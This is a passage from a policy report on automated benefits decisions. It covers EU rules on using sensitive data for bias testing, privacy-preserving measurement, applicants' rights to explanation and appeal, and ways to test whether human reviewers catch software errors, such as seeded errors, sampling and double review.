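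Explicit consent is one exception to Article 9, but van Bekkum thinks organisations often cannot obtain it validly. Most of the other exceptions that might fit require a specific EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data to correct bias in AI. The AI Act was the first EU law to allow this.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It did not cover deployers, or AI outside the high-risk categories. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced Article 10(5) with a wider permission, Article 4a, which has been law since 27 July 2026.

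Deployers of high-risk systems can now use the permission too, as can providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. Everyone who relies on it must be looking for bias that is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The same six conditions also apply to everyone:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
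- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
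- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these conditions into audit questions, such as whether the logs record every access, so that unauthorised viewing would be discovered. Such questions are useful because an auditor can answer them from records instead of relying on assurances.

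The European Union justified the extension by saying that bias can also come from what deployers do, and from systems that are not high-risk. Its example is a tool that assesses applications for public permits or licences. The case for including deployers is strong, because a provider may have tested its software on another country's applicants, while a benefits office using the software knows which applicants it has refused.

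In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the two data protection bodies supported the extension in principle. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that undetected bias may harm more people than the test puts at risk. But they feared abuse and wanted the permission for other systems limited to cases where the likely harm is serious enough. They also objected that the Commission's proposal had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The final law restored the stricter wording throughout. Its limit on other systems is looser than the two bodies might have liked, since "a negative impact on fundamental rights" can describe many errors.

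For applicants, a bigger weakness is that Article 4a expressly creates no duty for deployers to test anything, so an office that would rather not know can leave the permission unused. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias in their data, but for systems like the benefits software this duty starts only in December 2027. Article 4a also covers only AI, which excludes most software that follows fixed rules, although such rules can contain proxies too.

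The deletion rule also makes it harder to check whether a bias has returned. If the office corrects a bias in March and deletes the data, it cannot use them to test again in September. It can keep totals that identify nobody, but it would have to collect fresh data for a new test.

A separate proposal would let organisations use personal data to develop and run AI systems without first asking for consent. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed it. The proposal was not yet law in late November 2026, and the permission for bias testing does not depend on it.

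### Keeping group data apart from decisions

Pseudonymisation replaces a name or claim number with a code. The office keeps the key, which links codes to people, in a separate place with separate access rules. An analyst can then see that applicant T7Q4 has a disability and received a refusal, without seeing who T7Q4 is. The data remain personal data in law because the key exists. Even without the key, the data may identify someone who is the only applicant in a small town with a particular condition and three children.

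Separate custody goes further by preventing any single team from holding both the group data and the decisions. One unit might keep applicants' answers about ethnicity while another keeps the outcomes, and a program matches the records by code and releases only totals. An outside body, such as a statistics agency, would be more independent. But Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the data, so an office relying on that article would be safer using a separate unit of its own.

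Cryptography may offer a way round this problem. Keita's *Refining Regulation, Policy and Governance for More Effective Mitigation of Intersectional Discrimination* describes a protocol from FINDHR, a European research project on hiring software. The protocol uses multiparty computation, in which two or more organisations calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other.

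Suppose, as a simplified example, that the office has refused three applicants and wants to know how many belong to an ethnic minority. Each applicant's device records 1 for yes and 0 for no, splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it, and sends one part to each of two organisations.

| Applicant | True answer | Part sent to organisation A | Part sent to organisation B |
|---|---|---|---|
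| First | 1 | 412 | −411 |
| Second | 0 | −87 | 87 |
| Third | 1 | 250 | −249 |
| Total | 2 | 575 | −573 |

Neither organisation can tell from its own column who answered yes. When they add their totals, they get 2, the correct count. The two organisations need to be independent, because the protection disappears if they secretly pool their columns. It is an open question whether the parts count as data that another party can access under Article 4a, though it is hard to see what either organisation could learn from its own part.

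FINDHR's researchers also hope the method will make consent more valid. A job applicant has less reason to fear giving an honest answer if the employer never sees it.

### Asking people or guessing

All these methods assume that somebody already has the group data. Voluntary self-report is the most respectful way to collect it, because people describe themselves and can decline. The office should ask on a separate form and explain who will see the answer and that the claim does not depend on it.

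The weakness is that people who decline to answer may differ from those who do. Suppose the software wrongly decides the claims of 15 out of 100 minority applicants. Only 40 of the 100 fill in the form, and those who distrust the office are the least likely to respond. If three of the 40 had a wrong decision, the office will measure an error rate of 7.5%, half the true rate.

The alternative is to infer group membership, for example from surnames and postcodes to estimate ethnicity. This covers everyone, but wrong guesses tend to hide the difference in error rates between groups. If the true error rates are 15% for the minority and 4% for others, and only 60% of the people labelled as minority belong to it, the measured rate for that label is 10.6%. Area statistics can also mislead. In van Bekkum's example, figures on ethnicity by postcode describe the general population and probably do not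 represent students who receive grants.

Article 9 also applies to inferred characteristics. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic, such as a spouse's name that suggests sexual orientation, count as sensitive data. People may reasonably resent an office that guesses their ethnicity without asking, and most disabilities cannot be inferred from a surname. Inference is useful as a rough check for a large problem, but an office should not treat a small measured gap as reassurance.

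### Adding noise to published results

Even a total can expose someone. If the office's published count of errors about blind applicants rises from 15 to 16 in a week when only one blind person in town received a decision, the neighbours can work out that the office made an error about that person. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to a result before publication.

The privacy parameter, epsilon, controls the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e* to the power of epsilon, where *e* is about 2.718. With an epsilon of 0.1, the change is at most about 11%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about any individual. With an epsilon of 1.0, a result could be up to 2.7 times as likely with the person's data as without it.

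One person can change a simple count by at most one. For such a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The standard deviation, a measure of the noise's typical size, is √2 divided by epsilon, or about 14 when epsilon is 0.1 and about 1.4 when it is 1.0.

Suppose 100 of the applicants with unusual records have payslips from one country, and the software makes 15 errors about them. The noise does not depend on the size of the count, so it distorts the measured error rate most for the smallest group.

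| Group | True number of errors | Noise at 0.1, as a share of the count | Noise at 1.0, as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips from one country | 15 | 94% | 9% |
| All unusual records | 150 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary records | 350 | 4% | 0.4% |

At 0.1, the office would publish a count of zero or less for the smallest group about one time in nine. It would publish a count of four or less about one time in six, and four is roughly the count to expect if the software treated this group as well as everyone else. At 1.0, either result is extremely unlikely.

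Publishing more results makes this worse. If the office publishes separate counts by gender, ethnicity, religion and disability, each applicant appears in all four sets, and the privacy losses add up. To keep the total at 0.1, the office would have to use 0.025 for each set, which raises the noise to about 57. Publishing once a year helps with small groups, because noise of 14 distorts a count of 180 errors much less than a count of 15. However, this assumes that each person appears only once in the year. It also means that outsiders could fail to notice a bias for months.

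The 2020 United States census, which used differential privacy, confirms the problem and suggests a partial remedy. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods*, found that after noise was added, the raw counts were too inaccurate to be directly useful, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. Further processing, which made the figures consistent with one another, brought their accuracy close to that of the bureau's older method, but errors could still be relatively large in places with few people.

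Small groups can also get less accurate results when developers add noise during training to protect privacy, so this safeguard can create the kind of unequal error that the office is trying to find. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that software trained this way to identify gender from photographs became much less accurate for black faces than for white ones.

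The office can let a few authorised analysts run internal tests on the exact counts and fix the problems they find, while the public sees only noisy counts. This protects small groups better than adding noise everywhere, but outsiders then have to trust the office about these groups, for whom independent scrutiny matters most.

### People outside every category

Some people belong to groups too small for any of these measures to work. If three of the 10,000 applicants have the same rare disability and the software wrongly refuses one, the error rate is 33%, but one different decision would have made it 0% or 67%. Merging them into a category called "disabled" gives a more stable figure but hides them among people with quite different needs. Collecting more sensitive data would not help, because only three applicants have the disability.

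Keita stresses intersectional discrimination, in which two or more characteristics together cause a disadvantage that none of them causes alone. For example, software might work acceptably on average for women and for migrants but fail migrant women because it cannot read the kind of payslip their employers issue. Testing every combination of four yes-or-no characteristics means checking 16 groups, some of which will contain very few people.

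One response is to group cases by circumstances instead of identity. The office can compare error rates for people with one job and people with several, or for records that resemble the training data and records that do not. Irregular income is not a special category under Article 9, so the office can test whether it is linked to more errors without relying on Article 4a. These tests would find much of the harm to applicants with unusual records, whatever their ethnicity or health. Some circumstances, such as regular payments to a clinic, reveal sensitive facts and need the stricter protection.

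The office can also test the software with invented applications, which does not require a minimum number of real applicants. Suppose a man with a rare muscle disease receives public money each month to pay a personal assistant. The money passes through his bank account, and the software may count it as income. A tester can enter two applications that differ only in these payments and compare the results. If the results differ, the office has found an error that would affect every such applicant, even if only one applies each year.

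Invented cases reveal only the problems somebody thought to include. Staff who have never employed a personal assistant are unlikely to think of this one, so the office should pay people with rare disabilities, and the organisations that represent them, to help write the tests.

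## How affected people get a decision reviewed

Bias tests can find errors that affect many applicants, but someone wrongly refused benefits needs that decision changed. If software refuses a claim because it counted a €900 loan from the applicant's sister as monthly income, getting the refusal reversed takes several steps. The applicant has to learn that software made the decision, find out why, explain the loan to someone who can change the result, and get an answer. The law gives people rights at most of these steps, but they usually have to know about those rights and ask to use them.

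### Finding out that software decided

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to tell people about automated decisions that fall under Article 22, including the logic involved and the likely consequences. Organisations often put this information in a privacy notice, which an applicant may have scrolled past weeks before being refused. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, but someone who assumes an official read their claim has no reason to ask.

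Sometimes even the organisation doesn't know that its decisions are solely automated. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An employer that believes its recruiters are making the decisions will not tell rejected applicants that they can ask for a person to review them.

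Some newer rules also cover software that only advises. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision about them. In Australia, privacy policies must cover programs that "make or inform" significant decisions from 10 December 2026. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, published *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) for this change. People can still easily miss a privacy policy, so the decision letter is a better place for this information. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), advises organisations to explain in the letter how to challenge the decision. The ICO had not published the final version by mid-November 2026.

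### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

In October 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK went back to court. An expert in the case thought she should receive the data used, the formula, and the value the agency had given her for each factor. The Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

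In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, clearly enough for that person to contest the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to describe how far different data would have changed the result.

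This is a counterfactual explanation, and it would help the benefits applicant only if it happened to mention the €900 rather than, say, the three short jobs. The office should therefore also list the main facts it relied on, including the amount it counted as income.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that an organisation making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is an improvement for applicants because the company no longer makes the final decision. But the ruling came more than five years after the 2019 order, in a dispute about €120 a year, and few people would persist for that long.

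The GDPR gives organisations a month to respond to a request for an explanation, and up to three months if the request is complex. If the benefits office allows one month for an appeal, even an applicant with an ordinary request may have to appeal before learning why the office refused the claim. Putting the explanation in the refusal letter would solve this. The ICO's draft moves towards this by requiring information about the particular decision rather than a repeat of the privacy notice. For a loan, that might include the data used, the period they covered and the risk factors the system identified.

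### Explanations when a person made the decision

The right that CK used may not apply if a person was involved enough in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most Annex III systems, even when a person makes the decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

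Article 86 does not give anyone the right to have the decision changed. Applicants probably cannot rely on it until December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start.

### Reaching someone who can change the result

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest an automated decision. It applies when an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make the decision, so a benefits applicant would probably have to look for equivalent safeguards in the national law that authorises the benefits office's decisions.

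The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced Article 22C, which covers significant automated decisions whatever their legal basis. Organisations must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO describes this new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Unlike the EU's prohibition, the UK approach depends on people complaining.

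The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency (CPPA), require businesses to let people opt out of automated technology for significant decisions unless an exception applies. One exception covers businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Others cover some decisions about hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work, if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. In those cases, the business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal, so a rejected job applicant might be entitled to an explanation but not to have the decision reviewed.

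| | EU, under the GDPR | UK | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | On request | Required for each significant automated decision | On request |
| A person who can change the result | Article 22(3) or the law authorising the decision | Article 22C | Only if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
| Time to respond | One month, or three if complex | One month, or three if complex, under the draft guidance | 45 days, or 90 with an explanation for the delay |

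A review is useful only if the reviewer is free to reach a different result. The ICO's draft says that reviewers should have the discretion to alter the decision, and should see all the relevant data and consider any new evidence. Spot checks do not satisfy the right to a review, because the affected person does not start them. California's rules also require the reviewer to consider what the person submits.

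None of these rules expressly requires a reviewer who has not already handled the case. The benefits office should require one anyway, because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. The new reviewer could read the applicant's letter and bank statements before seeing the software's recommendation.

New evidence matters most when, as in this case, the original file lacks the decisive fact. A letter from the sister and proof of the transfer could settle the matter in minutes. If the evidence is unclear, the reviewer should be able to phone the applicant. The Global Privacy Assembly recommends such contact where appropriate.

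### Pausing the harm

An applicant may fall behind with the rent before anyone reads their appeal. The Global Privacy Assembly warns that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after they have felt the effects of a decision. But Article 22(3), Article 22C and the Californian appeal rules do not require organisations to suspend a decision while they review it. If a Californian business takes the full 90 days for a review, someone whose account it has blocked could lose three months' work.

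Article 18 of the GDPR lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. This might stop the benefits office from using the €900 figure in another decision, but it would not oblige the office to pay the claim.

Pausing a decision during a review is easiest when the office wants to stop an existing benefit, since it can keep paying until the review ends. A new applicant has no payments to continue, so the office would have to start paying provisionally. Some applicants would turn out not to be entitled to the money, and having to repay it could leave them in debt. The office can reduce this risk by deciding urgent appeals within days and paying provisionally when the applicant identifies a specific error. If every applicant had to wait, the people least able to go without the money would bear the full burden of the office's mistakes.

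### A reasoned answer

An applicant who receives a letter stating only that "we have reviewed your case and our decision is unchanged" cannot tell whether anyone considered the loan. In a proper answer, the reviewer would explain whether they accepted the sister's letter, which rule they applied and where the applicant can take the case next.

The right to be told why a review failed is less clear than the right to ask for one. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, an organisation that does not act on a request must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain or go to court. But an organisation that reviewed the case and upheld the decision could argue that it did act. National administrative law often requires public authorities to give reasons, which would help a benefits applicant more than a customer of a private lender. California's appeal rules do not expressly require an explanation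 of why an appeal failed.

The next step may be a complaint to the regulator, but this can be slow or achieve nothing. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action. The accusation does not prove that the ICO acted unlawfully, but applicants have good reason to want an effective review within the office that made the decision, since they may get little help elsewhere.

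### Appeals that everyone can use

The GDPR requires clear and plain language but has no general rule on translation. California requires businesses to provide appeal information in the languages they normally use for contracts and other consumer information, which doesn't help a bank customer whose language the bank has never used. A benefits office serves everyone in its area, so it should offer interpreters and translate at least the refusal and the appeal instructions.

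Accessible formats are just as necessary. A blind applicant may need a letter that screen-reading software can read, and a deaf applicant may need a sign-language interpreter instead of a phone number. California's rules require reasonable accessibility for people with disabilities and refer to recognised web standards for online notices.

People without internet access also need a way to appeal. California requires at least two ways to opt out, but an online business could meet that requirement with a web form and an email address, both of which need a connection. The benefits office should accept appeals by post, by phone and in person, and record spoken appeals for people who cannot write them.

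Identity checks can be another barrier to appeal. In California, a business may deny an appeal if it cannot verify the person's identity within 45 days. Someone whose foreign documents the software misread may fail this check for the same reason. Staff therefore need another way to verify identity, so that the original error does not also block the appeal.

Many applicants will need help. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can ask certain non-profit organisations to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, much as a human rights organisation complained for the French Uber drivers. For an internal appeal, the benefits office should accept a relative, social worker or advice centre as a representative if the applicant gives permission.

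The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people increasingly use AI to request their personal data. AI could help someone who finds official letters difficult, but it may also add false details that weaken a good case.

### Who appeals, and how often they win

Medicare Advantage plans, private American health insurance plans that mainly cover people over 65, often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

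The figures combine decisions by software with decisions by staff, so they show how people use appeals rather than how accurate the software is. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so fewer than 82% of the unappealed refusals may have been wrong. But so few patients appeal, and so many of those appeals succeed, that some patients who accepted a refusal probably received the wrong decision.

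Part of the problem is that some people do not know they can ask for a review. In a 2024 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, fewer than half of the insured adults who reported a billing error had challenged it. The most common reason for not doing so was that they did not know they could, especially among younger people and those on low incomes. The survey concerned medical bills, but many people who apply for benefits also do not know they can challenge a decision.

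Suppose that, among people who receive a wrong decision, 20% of those with ordinary records appeal, but only 4% of those with unusual records do. These rates are invented, and the table leaves out appeals against correct decisions.

| | Unusual records | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 150 | 350 |
| Appeals | 6 | 70 |
| Appeals per 1,000 applicants | 6 | 7.8 |
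| Wrong decisions left if every appeal succeeds | 144 | 280 |
| Error rate after appeals | 14.4% | 3.1% |

The software is almost four times as likely to be wrong about people with unusual records as about everyone else, but a manager who looked only at appeals would think it worked slightly better for them. Even if every appeal succeeded, the ratio between the two groups' error rates would rise from 3.9 to 4.6.

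The ICO's draft advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions after a challenge, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. This is sensible, but an office that receives six appeals a month may have too few to reveal a pattern, particularly if they concern different problems, such as foreign payslips and irregular income. People whom the software wrongly approves have little reason to appeal. To find the remaining errors, the office also has to check unchallenged decisions.

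## Measuring whether oversight works

The benefits office needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they add. The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers reject or change, because the software can track it automatically. But good and bad reviewers can have the same rate.

### One override rate, three results

Suppose reviewers override 245 of the month's 10,000 decisions, or 2.45%. The software got 500 of the decisions wrong, but the office does not know which ones.

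| What the reviewers did | Errors caught | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrode only errors | 245 | 0 | 255 |
| Caught 30% of errors, spoiled 1% of right decisions | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Overrode at random | 12 | 233 | 721 |

Reviewers who override at random catch about 12 errors, because 5% of all decisions are wrong. They leave far more wrong decisions than the software made, but a manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell them from the reviewers in the first row. Agreement rates, such as the 95% that auditors found for VioGén, have the same weakness.

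The override rate can sometimes prove that review is failing. If a separate check shows that the software makes 500 errors a month and reviewers override it 245 times, they missed at least 255 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a system with known errors is not reviewing it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

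Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity, or how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, or how readily the reviewer objects. An override rate combines the two. In the theory's standard model, a reviewer who catches 30% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of right decisions is about as sensitive as one who catches 60% and wrongly overturns 6%. But in the benefits office, the first would leave 445 wrong decisions and the second 770. A manager who told reviewers to be more critical might therefore double the share of errors caught and still end up with many more wrong decisions.

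Some errors also matter more than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer who corrects ten underpayments of €5 but misses a refusal that causes someone to lose their home has a high catch rate but has prevented little harm.

### Planting errors

Airports have long used a more direct test called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item, in case the bag also contains a real one.

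*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of results from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake items and 728 screeners. It compared screeners' scores on the fake items with results from almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. Screeners who spotted more fake items also found more real ones, so the scores were a useful measure of skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the fake ones. Some fake images were probably too easy, and screeners may have learned to recognise others over the four years.

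The benefits office could run a similar test by adding deliberately wrong decisions, called seeded errors, to its reviewers' ordinary work. It needs its own test because published catch rates may not apply to its reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks.

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 15. The catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 17% and 43%. If reviewers also change 1% of right decisions to wrong ones, they must catch more than 19% of errors to do more good than harm, so the office cannot quite rule out that review makes decisions worse. With 200 planted errors and 60 caught, the margin falls to about six points, and the office can be fairly confident that review helps overall.

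To find out whether review helps people with unusual records, the office has to plant enough errors in their files. If it planted 50 errors in proportion to the size of each group, only about five would be in unusual files. It could instead plant 50 in each group. If three-minute reviews had the uneven results assumed earlier, reviewers would catch about five of the 50 errors in unusual files and 19 in ordinary ones. That difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

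The kind of error planted in a test also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Seven errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may do better than these systems, but some planted files should still lack the decisive fact, as in the refusal based on the sister's loan. A colleague should be ready to play the applicant if the reviewer phones.

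Reviewers should also get only their usual three minutes for each planted file. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that could look up one figure caught about a third of the planted errors in financial summaries, while one allowed nine lookups caught them all. The test did not involve people, but extra checking time would probably inflate human reviewers' catch rates too.

Planted errors show only which errors reviewers catch. To count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, the office can have an experienced colleague recheck the overrides. At 15 minutes each, rechecking all 245 overrides would take about 61 hours.

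### Keeping real applicants out of the test

The Global Privacy Assembly calls its version of this test "secret shopping". An organisation gives overseers incorrect decisions to see whether they notice. Under the EDPS checklist, planted anomalies are acceptable only if they do not affect individuals or impair the operators' work.

The safest test cases are invented applications, or closed cases with a known answer and no identifying details. The office attaches a wrong recommendation and a hidden marker that blocks letters and payments, so no one is affected if a reviewer approves a planted refusal. The marker should also keep the file out of the office's statistics and the software's training data, or the software could be trained on the planted error.

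Testing a reviewer with a false recommendation on a live application is riskier. The office would have to discard the reviewer's answer and have someone else review the real recommendation, much as a screener rechecks the bag. The applicant would wait longer, and a technical fault could cause a real refusal.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fake images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who queries a strange payment and learns that the file is not a test might drop a justified suspicion. The office could avoid this by waiting until the end of the day to reveal which files were planted.

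### Checking decisions afterwards

Planted errors test for mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, the office has to sample real decisions and work out the right answer for each. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which here means 1,000 decisions a month.

A random sample of 1,000 records would contain only about 100 unusual ones. If the decisions on 15 of those were wrong, the office would know the group's error rate only to within about seven percentage points. Stratified sampling, which takes a fixed number from each group, gives a better estimate for the smaller group.

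| Sample of 1,000 decisions | Unusual records checked | Margin around their 15% error rate | Ordinary records checked | Margin around their 3.9% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 7 points | 900 | 1.3 points |
| Stratified, half from each group | 500 | 3 points | 500 | 1.7 points |

The office then has to weight the results by the size of each group. A simple average of the stratified sample would give an error rate of about 9.4%, almost twice the real 5%, because half the sample comes from a tenth of the applicants.

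The EDPS also recommends checking more decisions where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors for the same effort, but some of the decisions checked in each group should still be chosen at random. Otherwise the office will rarely examine cases where the software is wrong but its confidence is high.

Sampling mostly finds harm late. A refusal might take effect on 3 March, enter the sample in early April and reach a checker two weeks later, after the applicant has missed a rent payment. A 10% random sample would also include only about 15 of the 150 wrong decisions about people with unusual records. If one of those 15 involved a misread foreign payslip, the office would need to search all its decisions for similar payslips and reopen the affected cases. The office could check the sample before sending letters, but then even applicants with correct decisions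 would wait.

The checkers may also be wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions by a medical AI system. Their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Benefits rules leave less room for disagreement, but the office should still have two people check part of the sample independently. If checkers notice only 80% of the errors in unusual files, a true error rate of 15% in those files will look like 12%.

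### Two independent reviewers

Two reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors together catch 51%, because both miss 70% of 70%, or 49%. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. If either reviewer's objection is enough to change a decision, they catch 255 errors but wrongly change 189 correct decisions. Using two reviewers then takes twice the work and leaves 434 wrong decisions, only 11 fewer than with one reviewer.

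Sending disagreements to a third person works better. The two reviewers would disagree about roughly 400 cases. If a senior colleague resolved them all correctly, about 246 wrong decisions would remain. This would take 100 hours at 15 minutes per case. The EDPS checklist asks for a documented procedure of this kind. But the first two reviews would take 1,000 hours for all 10,000 applications, so the office would have time to do this for only some applications.

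The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose half the errors are in familiar-looking files, where each reviewer catches 60%, and half are in unfamiliar ones, where neither catches any because they share the same prejudice or lack of knowledge. Each catches 30% overall, but together they catch only 42%. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 errors and all the systems together found 93, so the systems missed only some of the same errors. Two reviewers with the same training and manager may have more missed errors in common.

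Independent double review can also help the office estimate the total number of errors. Suppose each reviewer finds 150 genuine errors, and 45 of these are on both lists. The first reviewer has then found 30% of the second reviewer's errors. If the first reviewer also catches 30% of errors in general, there are about 500 in total. With the shared blind spot, however, 90 errors would be on both lists, and the estimate would fall to 250 because it would leave out the errors that neither reviewer can see.

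Reviewers must judge separately for any of this to work. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel arrangement from a sequential one, in which the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first's decision. A second reviewer who sees the first answer may follow it, and each reviewer may rely on the other to be careful. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their template for planning oversight on a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

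### Reviewers without the software

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, but that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends periodic tests in which operators decide without the system's support.

Such a test can also show why reviewers miss errors. The office could give half its reviewers a set of closed cases with the software's wrong recommendations and the other half the same cases without them. If the second group does much better, the recommendations are misleading reviewers, and the office should change the screen or the order in which reviewers see the material. If both groups do badly, the reviewers probably lack the knowledge, time or information to decide such cases, and a better screen would not be enough.

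### Rotation and workload caps

Test results can also show how long someone should do this work without a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of airport screeners in which detection of fake items began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection fell by only 2% at first, but the decline accelerated as the shift went on. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

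Reading benefit files is different from looking for knives, so the office should not copy the 20-minute limit. It could compare how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift, pooling several months to get enough cases, and set its maximum workload accordingly. The EDPS checklist also suggests rotating staff between tasks, so that the work does not become a habit, and giving rest periods to people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. But if rotation is frequent, a reviewer who has just learned to read foreign payslips may have to move on.

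### Decision logs and outside audits

A useful log would include, for each case, the software's recommendation, the documents the reviewer opened, the time taken, the decision and any later correction. If reviewers typically spend 40 seconds on cases that need 15 minutes, the office has good evidence of a problem. A long review time is much weaker evidence that oversight is working, since the reviewer may not have been working on the case the whole time.

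In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, the ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. It also expects a written test plan that sets the sample size, target accuracy and error tolerance. It treats reviewers as a possible source of errors and asks for a way to re-examine or overturn decisions if, for instance, there is "one rogue human reviewer". This is especially important when software learns from reviewers' decisions.

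An office that tests itself may be tempted to choose errors that are easy to catch or to explain away bad results, so outside auditors should repeat some of the tests. The EDPS wants audits to cover the reviewers as well as the software, including how much they depend on its outputs and whether their workplace encourages them to challenge those outputs.

Auditors can end up checking documents instead of results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers detect errors. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation can complete it without having effective oversight. Experiments test effectiveness directly but need money and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat them when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two,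 for example by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. At the benefits office, auditors could use a checklist to establish whether reviewers can open bank statements, then plant errors to test whether reviewers use the statements well.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

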